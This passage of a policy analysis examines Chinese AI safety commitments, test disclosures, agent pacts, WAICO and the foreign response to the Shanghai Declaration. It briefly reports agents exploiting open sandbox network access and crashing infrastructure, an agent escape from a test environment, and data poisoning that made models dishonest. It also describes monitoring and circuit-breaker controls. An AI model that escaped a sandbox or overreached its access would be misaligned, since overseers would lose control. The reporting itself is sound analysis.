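None of the three had fulfilled the commitments when AI Frontiers examined them in autumn 2025. Compliance was patchy elsewhere too, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of developers with safety frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least 12. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, lists 12 developers with published policies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

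By December 2025, Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies' safety practices. The reviewers still thought that companies' disclosures fell short and left important risks under-addressed. What Z.ai shared is useful, but it doesn't tell the public at what point the company would hold back a model. It is unclear whether any of the three Chinese signatories has published a full framework since then.

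### What developers publish about their tests

As a baseline, Concordia AI's 2025 report on AI safety in China found that nine of 13 leading Chinese developers had published technical reports on their models and three had included specific safety results, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. None had published results on loss of control or on help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

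The best evidence from 2026 comes from the American research firm SemiAnalysis, whose findings are reported in the Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm checked 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It looked for specific results tied to a named model, such as how often the model produced harmful answers or how often attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded. It did not count general statements that a model had been trained for safety.

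| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Seven of the nine companies, or their subsidiaries, had signed the AI Safety Commitments. The exceptions were Moonshot and StepFun.

These figures do not show whether the commitments made a difference. Many of the models came out before December 2024, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. The companies may also have run tests they did not publish.

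The figures do not prove that a signatory broke its commitments. These require companies to test their models and to disclose their safety practices and their models' limitations, but not to publish test results. Alibaba could red-team every model, keep the results private and still meet the commitment to test. To outsiders, a company that tested nothing would look much the same.

More worryingly, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Concordia AI had found a similar gap a year earlier, so the 2025 renewal, which included a promise to prevent "frontier" risks, had not closed it.

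Government rules may account for some of the silence. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. Z.ai removed its public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model and said future findings would appear through state databases. A company is unlikely to keep a voluntary promise of transparency when officials want to control the information.

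Companies do reveal some problems in technical papers. Colville found accounts of agents that exploited network access their sandboxes left open, and in some cases crashed the company's own infrastructure. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming someone else's systems.

Z.ai and MiniMax also disclosed information while preparing to list on the stock market. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes these disclosures as a new way to see how major developers think about safety. Both companies had signed the AI Safety Commitments a year earlier, but the disclosures came only with the share sales.

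Some Chinese developers showed signs of change in autumn 2026. Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of GLM-5.3 and steps by Moonshot to curb the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. ByteDance's new department fits the pledge to set up safety teams, though it came almost two years after the company's cloud business signed. Moonshot was not among the original signatories, which suggests that security scares or official pressure can lead a developer to act without a pledge.

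### Testing by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Chinese researchers have produced the kind of framework that the Seoul signatories promised. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation of people, AI research that escapes oversight, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

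The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. A model below both is in the green zone and can go into ordinary use with continued monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

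The two organisations then tested 18 leading models, Chinese and foreign, and found that none had crossed a red line. According to AI Frontiers, they used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the methods had moved closer to British and American ones. A 2026 update added harder hacking exercises. It also found that contaminating 1% to 5% of a model's training data could make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

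This shows that Chinese institutions can do such tests and publish the results. But the laboratory doesn't control Alibaba's or DeepSeek's releases, and developers don't have to stop at its red lines. The local government, Xuhui district, also did something more practical than issue a declaration when it co-hosted the WAIC session where the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented its safety work.

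Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models without waiting for their developers to report. It first covered 15 developers and four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, a risk index combines a model's ability to do harm with the strength of its safeguards. A capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can therefore get a lower risk score than a weaker model that answers them.

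*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported the first results. Over a year, the highest index reached so far rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The index stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, while for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models it rose early and then fell. All three Chinese companies had signed the AI Safety Commitments, but they were also under pressure from regulators and customers, so the fall is consistent with the pledge having helped but doesn't show that it did.

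In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Version 2.0 of its platform, released at WAIC on 19 July, showed risk indices up severalfold and several models past a key threshold. Some of the increase could come from changes to the tests, and the platform also covers foreign models. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that voluntary promises were keeping risks in check.

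### The pacts of 2026 and the White House accord

Chinese companies have long signed self-discipline pacts. The internet industry had one by 2002, which aimed for both better conduct and the industry's "sound development" (translated in CECC's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry*, 2002). Two pacts from 2026 take the same approach to AI agents.

The first deals with personal data, such as the name, illness and calendar an agent may need to book a user's doctor's appointment. The Internet Society of China released the pact in Beijing in July with 31 companies as first signatories, including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The signatories are to control risks when they collect, store and process such data. 新浪网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范*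 (2026) adds that officials from the industry ministry and the market regulator attended, and that CAICT's chief engineer explained the contents.

The second is the agent pact that 20 organisations released in Wuzhen in November, which covers safety in more depth. 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) lists risk assessment, monitoring while an agent runs, and a "circuit breaker" that stops it if it behaves abnormally. The aim is to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or getting out of control. Under the pact, users should keep the final say on important matters, and companies should guard against agents that flatter or manipulate users.

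This brings back a concern that was dropped from the AI Safety Commitments in 2025. But the effect of a circuit breaker depends on how each company defines abnormal behaviour. If one company's agent stops after a single unauthorised payment and another's stops after a hundred, both companies could say they have kept the pact.

An American accord on frontier AI from the same autumn also has no penalties, though President Trump called it morally binding. The heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, OpenAI's president, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. CCTV News describes four layers of checks. Companies are to monitor their models and stop them from breaking into other systems, set up an internal team to fix problems, bring in an independent outside reviewer, and have an independent board committee confirm that the fixes happen.

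| Text | Who promised | What outsiders could check | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, 2024–25 | 17 companies at first, 22 by July 2025 | Whether a company has published its models' limitations | CAICT collects examples of good practice |
| Personal data pact, July 2026 | 31 companies at first | Little without access to company systems | No outside reviewer reported |
| Wuzhen agent pact, November 2026 | 20 organisations | Whether an agent asks before important actions | Industry bodies and the public |
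| White House accord, September 2026 | Leaders of major US technology companies | Whether a reviewer and a board committee exist | An independent reviewer and the board committee |

The accord is easier to check than the Wuzhen pledge because it requires particular people to do particular jobs. For example, a journalist can ask Google who its outside reviewer is. The Wuzhen signatories accept public supervision, but the public cannot see how an agent's safeguards work. The accord still depends on companies choosing a demanding reviewer, and a reviewer is of limited use if nobody outside the company sees the findings.

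Researchers can make even vague promises somewhat easier to judge by breaking them into specific indicators. One team split eight promises from the 2023 White House commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on public evidence. Researchers could do the same for the six original AI Safety Commitments, though many Chinese companies would probably score poorly simply because they publish so little.

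### Do pledges prepare standards and laws?

The evidence so far supports the sceptics. None of the Chinese pledges has a known penalty for breaking it, the reporting under the AI Safety Commitments was generic, and the gap in published tests for extreme risks remained in 2026. Defenders of the pledges can answer that disclosure is the wrong measure, because a pledge may matter more as practice for binding rules.

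The protection of minors seems at first to support the case for voluntary pledges. In September 2025, 40 companies, research institutes and law firms backed a consensus on ethical norms for children's use of AI (MLex, *Chinese AI firms, tech giants back ethical norms to protect minors*, 2025). About five weeks later, the Cyber Security Association of China published a voluntary industry standard, *Guidelines for providing generative artificial intelligence services to minors* (2025). MiniMax, Alibaba and iFlytek backed the consensus and helped draft the standard. By April 2026, the government had banned virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China.

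The standard came out five weeks after the consensus, which is very little time to write one, so its drafters had probably started before the consensus was published. MLex also described the consensus as aligned with Beijing's call for guardrails. The government's priorities may well have led to all three texts.

With agents, by contrast, the companies followed the state. National guidance on connecting agents was out by July 2026, and etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準應用推進，首批智能體身份碼完成發放* (2026) reported that more than 2,000 agents already had identity codes. The Wuzhen pact, which promised to make agents work together, came more than three months later. The order to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents also came before the pact. CAICT described the pact as carrying out a task from the government's May policy on agents, which called for stronger industry self-discipline.

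Pledges could still influence the details of later rules, because some of the same people work on both. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's working group on AI safety and that CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair. Both are also among CnAISDA's leaders. If companies tell CAICT that a certain test is too slow or easy to cheat, that knowledge can reach the people who write standards. This benefit is plausible, but outsiders can't see the meetings where it would occur.

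The effect of a pledge also depends heavily on whether a regulator gets involved. In June 2026 major platforms agreed on a pact against false and damaging content about companies and entrepreneurs, including negative material made with AI. The CAC had guided the drafting and said it would supervise the platforms' compliance, etnet reported. CAICT, which follows up on the AI Safety Commitments, is a think tank and has no comparable power over developers.

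Cities could use the same method. In October 2026 Beijing's market regulator had eight companies, including Baidu and Tencent, sign a pact on online marketing, according to IT之家's *北京组织百度、巨量引擎、腾讯、快手、京东集团、美团、360、凤凰网签署《互联网营销宣传自律公约》*. They agreed to keep electronic records for at least three years and to label advertising made with deepfake technology. Much of the pact builds on existing advertising and consumer law, so any improvement would be hard to credit to the pact alone. But an inspector can check whether Baidu still has a two-year-old record. Shanghai could ask local developers such as MiniMax and SenseTime to sign an equally specific pledge, for example to publish safety results with every major model.

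## How have foreign governments and international bodies received the declarations?

When Chen Jining released the Shanghai Declaration in July 2024, he said the city looked forward to a "positive response" from governments, scientists and industry, China Daily reported. The text itself has received very little response. Foreign governments and international bodies have commented much more on China's national position, especially since Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC in July 2026 and the founding of WAICO the day before.

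### Responses to the Shanghai Declaration itself

Few, if any, foreign governments or international bodies appear to have endorsed the Shanghai Declaration or cited it in official documents. A speech or bilateral communiqué may have mentioned it without attracting much notice. The Declaration has no list of signatories, so a government that supported it would have had to say so separately.

The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) had the best opportunity to respond to the Declaration. Its director general, Gerd Müller, opened a centre for AI in manufacturing at the same ceremony where Chen released the Declaration. The city government and the industry ministry support the centre, according to UNIDO (2024). UNIDO's news release covers the speeches, Müller's meeting with Shanghai's mayor and a visit to a sewage works, but not the Declaration. It twice mentions the resolution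 on AI capacity-building that the UN General Assembly had adopted three days earlier, and Müller offered UNIDO's help in carrying out that resolution.

UNIDO's work with Shanghai doesn't depend on the Declaration. A year earlier, at WAIC, UNIDO launched the alliance to which the centre belongs (UNIDO, 2023). China's mission later told an alliance forum that China supports UNIDO's AI work with staff and money. UNIDO sent a delegation to WAIC again in July 2026 (UNIDO, 2026). The centre is therefore evidence that an international body will work with Shanghai, but not that it has adopted the city's principles.

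*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also lists the centre. The same page includes several non-binding regional texts, such as the Windhoek Statement on AI in Southern Africa, but not the Shanghai Declaration. The entries are arranged by organisation, so a city's text may have had no obvious place among them.

Two research surveys also omit the Declaration. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024), published three months after the Declaration, lists 20 examples of AI governance initiatives. They include voluntary codes from Canada and Microsoft, but the only Chinese entry is the measures on labelling AI-generated content. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compares 15 international instruments and institutions, including China's national Initiative of 2023. Neither survey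 was meant to be complete, so the omissions are only weak evidence that foreign researchers considered the Declaration unimportant.

Foreigners who noticed the Declaration generally treated it as China's rather than Shanghai's. The American law firm Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024) called it a refinement of the 2023 Initiative, and New Atlas called it China's "official guidelines". A foreign ministry that took the same view would have had little reason to respond to the Declaration separately from the Initiative.

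Some groups of governments responded to the Initiative. In September 2024, two months after the Declaration, African countries welcomed the Initiative in an action plan agreed with China in Beijing, according to Lingua Sinica, which tracks Chinese diplomacy on AI. A year later, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China, Russia and India, issued a statement on AI at its summit in Tianjin. The statement mentions the "Shanghai Spirit", which is the group's motto and is unrelated to the city's Declaration.

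A text with a Chinese city's name can win international backing when an international body sponsors it. In 2019 a conference in Beijing adopted the Beijing Consensus on AI and Education, a text from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, with Chinese government funding. UNESCO and China's education ministry organised a forum on implementing it in December 2020. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes both events as examples of China's influence at UNESCO. The Beijing Consensus is not a local declaration, but unlike the Shanghai Declaration, it had an international sponsor and a follow-up meeting.

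### Guterres and WAICO in July 2026

WAIC 2026 drew much more attention from foreign leaders than the 2025 conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Kazakhstan's president, and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended in person. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reports that Guterres spoke by video at the 2025 opening, where the French president's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, called for urgent global action.

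In Shanghai, Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. This was welcome to Chinese leaders, who make the same complaint about the United States. But much of his speech promoted the UN's own work. He said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. He also asked governments for common approaches to testing and told AI companies to use only renewable energy by 2030. UN News' report on the speech, *Guterres* (2026), doesn't mention WAICO or any city text.

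However, Guterres had attended the signing of WAICO's founding agreement the day before. His presence gave the new body some prestige, although it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). In September he also welcomed a statement on frontier AI that China had not signed, so his attendance does not show UN approval of China's whole approach.

Ten of WAICO's 29 founders are African. Another 11, including China, are in East, South or Central Asia. The rest are Oman, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. No member of the G7 or the European Union joined. India did not join either, according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026). Thailand is not a founder, even though its prime minister came to the conference.

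The agreement commits WAICO to international cooperation and to AI development in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). This wording does not specify how much of WAICO's work will concern safety. The Chair's Statement puts more emphasis on helping developing countries build their AI industries and skills.

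Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University, tried to measure how WAICO's plans differed from existing bodies. They scored each of their 15 cases on how strongly it emphasises certain principles and combined the scores in a simple formula:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each principle counts for 0, 0.5 or 1. WAICO scored +2, the Bletchley summit −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. The researchers concluded that no existing organisation combined WAICO's three main features: membership open to every country, no test of political values, and an agenda that puts development first.

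The formula subtracts safety from development, so a document that strongly supports both gets the same score as one that mentions neither. This weakness matters for Chinese texts. WAICO's position is also less unusual than the conclusion suggests. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is open to all countries too and scored +1, so whether WAICO is alone in its part of the map depends partly on where one draws the line.

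The same researchers gave WAICO one point out of five for organisation, because in June 2026 it had no charter, secretariat, budget or voting rules. The July agreement has since defined its membership. China Daily's summary of the agreement doesn't cover who pays or how members vote.

### Does the 2026 Chair's Statement repeat the Declaration?

The Chair's Statement from WAIC 2026 repeats some of the Shanghai Declaration's safety language, but much of its content is new. The table compares the English texts of the two documents. The statement's text comes from the news site Jiemian, and the declaration's from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, which published it in 2024.

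| Subject | Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | Chair's Statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists, extremists and organised crime | Prevent their use of AI for illegal activities | Nearly the same list of groups, plus global crisis and emergency mechanisms |
| Disinformation | A pledge to combat it | None |
| Levels of risk | A testing and assessment system | "Tiered and category-based management" |
| Human control | Only for AI used in governance | AI "always remains under human control" |
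| Frontier models | None | Prudent research, guardrails and safe deployment |
| AI agents | None | Clear limits on their authority, with ways to trace their behaviour |
| Critical infrastructure | None | Warns of threats to finance, electricity, telecoms and transport |

The closest matches are the passages on terrorists and criminals and those on sorting AI by risk. Both points were already in the 2023 national Initiative, so neither shows that the drafters borrowed from the Declaration.

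The new points were probably prompted more by events than by any earlier text. Companies were selling agents by 2026, and governments were worried about models that could attack computer systems. The statement also asks the world's leading AI companies to develop models carefully, whereas the Declaration only encouraged self-discipline norms for the industry.

### The September statement and the US–China talks

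On 21 September 2026, 20 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on frontier AI during the UN General Assembly in New York. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated it. China and the United States did not sign. Britain, France, Italy and Japan were also missing from the initial list in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, so a country's absence doesn't prove that it opposed the statement.

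The signatories call for mandatory testing before companies deploy a system, and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to develop common standards and shared ways of reporting serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new international institution, which could help verify that countries follow the standards and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The Shanghai Declaration encourages testing too, but does not include capability thresholds, independent evaluators or incident reporting.

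The Straits Times reports nothing to suggest that the drafters used the Declaration or any other Chinese city's text. It links the statement to recent incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July, and to warnings from scientists and executives. The statement is closer to China's national position on one point. The 2023 Initiative supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, while the Declaration refers more vaguely to a global "mechanism".

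Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa helped found WAICO in July and then signed the September statement. They evidently saw no conflict between the two, which is a reason not to treat WAICO's members as a bloc that has rejected stricter controls on frontier AI.

The United States and China were meanwhile talking directly. They had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May, AP reported. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, to stop an accident or misunderstanding from turning into a national security crisis. If an American model escaped from a laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, for example, a quick warning could keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate.

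VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the system was not yet working by mid-November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said the two sides would also look for ways to share methods of testing advanced AI. The Shanghai Declaration's clause on sharing test practices concerns international organisations and professional institutes. Shenzhen's role was to host the summit. VOA mentions no city declaration, and two governments worried about dangerous models would hardly need one to think of sharing test methods.

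American diplomats use city names in the same way. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partner countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns AI supply chain security. San Francisco's city government was not a party to it.

### Scientists' statements from Beijing and Shanghai

Some of the best-known safety statements named after Chinese cities come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists drew up red lines. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a passage from their statement on how cooperation between scientists and governments helped prevent nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The scientists thought that advanced AI called for similar cooperation.

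The group's 2023 statement, from a meeting in Britain, had already called for more than any Chinese city's text does. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. If a system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down immediately. Another statement, from a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, called for safety assurances from developers and red lines that governments could verify.

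These statements express the views of the scientists who signed them. Many of the signatories are foreign, such as the Canadian computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and none of them can commit Beijing or Shanghai to anything. Chen Jining's meeting with Hinton before WAIC 2025 showed Shanghai's interest in the subject, but it did not make the scientists' demands city policy. The scientists called for red lines in their own Shanghai statement, which is separate from the Shanghai Declaration, and the city has not made that call.

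### Is China willing to cooperate on safety?

The most hopeful reading is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. The paper argues that China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance. Its evidence includes Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and his 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. It also quotes China's UN ambassador, who said in 2023 that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments.

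The memo doesn't cite the Shanghai Declaration or any other local text, even though MIRI was looking for this kind of evidence. The Declaration's safety clauses barely cover superintelligence or loss of control, so they would have added little to MIRI's case.

MIRI collected encouraging statements in its memo and didn't weigh them against discouraging ones. About a third of the entries quote individual scholars, such as Zeng Yi, who don't speak for the government. The nuclear agreement is stronger evidence than the speeches because Xi made it with another head of state, though it covers only one use of AI.

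Before a Trump–Xi summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that contacts close to Chinese regulators still understood safety mainly as security and control of information, while developers treated it as a matter of obeying the rules and few made loss of control a priority. He thinks proposals to stop criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons have a better chance in Beijing than proposals about systems that escape human control.

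In the same collection, Paul Triolo sees more change. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute, because the country is building a network instead. In his account, Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the tools for testing advanced models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. He concedes that the laboratory builds models itself and has no known legal power to demand access to other companies' models before release.

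Analysts also disagree about why Xi brought up loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the remark Xi's first known mention of the danger specifically in AI. But she points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal that defines human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change to China's progress. She argues that officials saw the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant when Chinese models lagged behind, but that they now need to address foreign concerns if they want to lead.

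The evidence supports MIRI's claim that China is willing to talk, but it is much weaker on whether China would accept limits on its own developers. The incident-notification system would be a good test, since each government would have to admit embarrassing accidents to its main rival. Its slow start doesn't show which side, if either, is holding it up.

### An offer to developing countries

Many analysts think China's main audience is the developing world. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing wants these countries' support in setting international rules, and that cheap Chinese models that anyone can download make its offer attractive. Johanna Costigan writes in the DigiChina forum that Washington may dismiss Xi's lines about cultural diversity, but they were not aimed at Washington. Most countries have no leading AI company and fear being left out.

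This reading has the most evidence. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and offered 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. WAICO's membership also fits this reading, as does the Shanghai Declaration, which calls for fair distribution of AI infrastructure and a stronger voice for developing countries. The city released the declaration alongside a UNIDO centre meant to help those countries.

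China may be turning to developing countries partly as a defence against isolation. Qiao-Franco and van Beek argue that analysts often overlook China's insecurity. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Western governments have formed technology partnerships around "democratic values". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar interpretation of the 2023 Initiative, as a response to Western efforts to counter China's position in AI.

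Sources in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* disagree about what China would gain. Hao expects countries that adopt Chinese models and technical standards to become more closely tied to China, as many did through the Belt and Road Initiative. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University replies that China's concern about the digital divide is genuine, and that it is far-fetched to see technical training as a way of imposing values. Both could be right, since a Zambian official might learn useful skills on a Chinese course and later buy the Chinese system she was trained on.

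The offer also has weaknesses. Its 5,000 training places over five years amount to only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. Chatham House cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models, which would remove much of their appeal. Costigan adds that China's own claim to be a developing country is becoming harder to believe.

### Display without substance?

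The Business Times' *Waico* reports that people in the West tend to see the founding of WAICO as a show. Csernatoni complained more broadly in 2024 about "summit pageantry", meaning prominent international meetings that produce mostly symbolic declarations. She was writing about events such as the Bletchley and Seoul summits, not Shanghai, but the Shanghai Declaration does worse by her standard than Seoul, where companies at least signed a document.

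Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in the DigiChina forum that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations have not been particularly successful. She finds WAICO's offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it is gaining ground.

Graylin gives the best answer to the sceptics. He accepts that WAICO is meant to compete with Western-led institutions, but points out that its plans for training and access to computing power closely match those of the proposed UN fund. He therefore recommends that Western countries take part in WAICO as observers and help write its testing standards. He argues that staying away would leave China to shape how developing countries build their AI capacity.

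The Business Times also argues that WAICO is more than a show and could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority, through practical help such as training officials or supplying models and tests. The Shanghai Declaration came with no such help of its own, so foreign governments had much less reason to respond to it.
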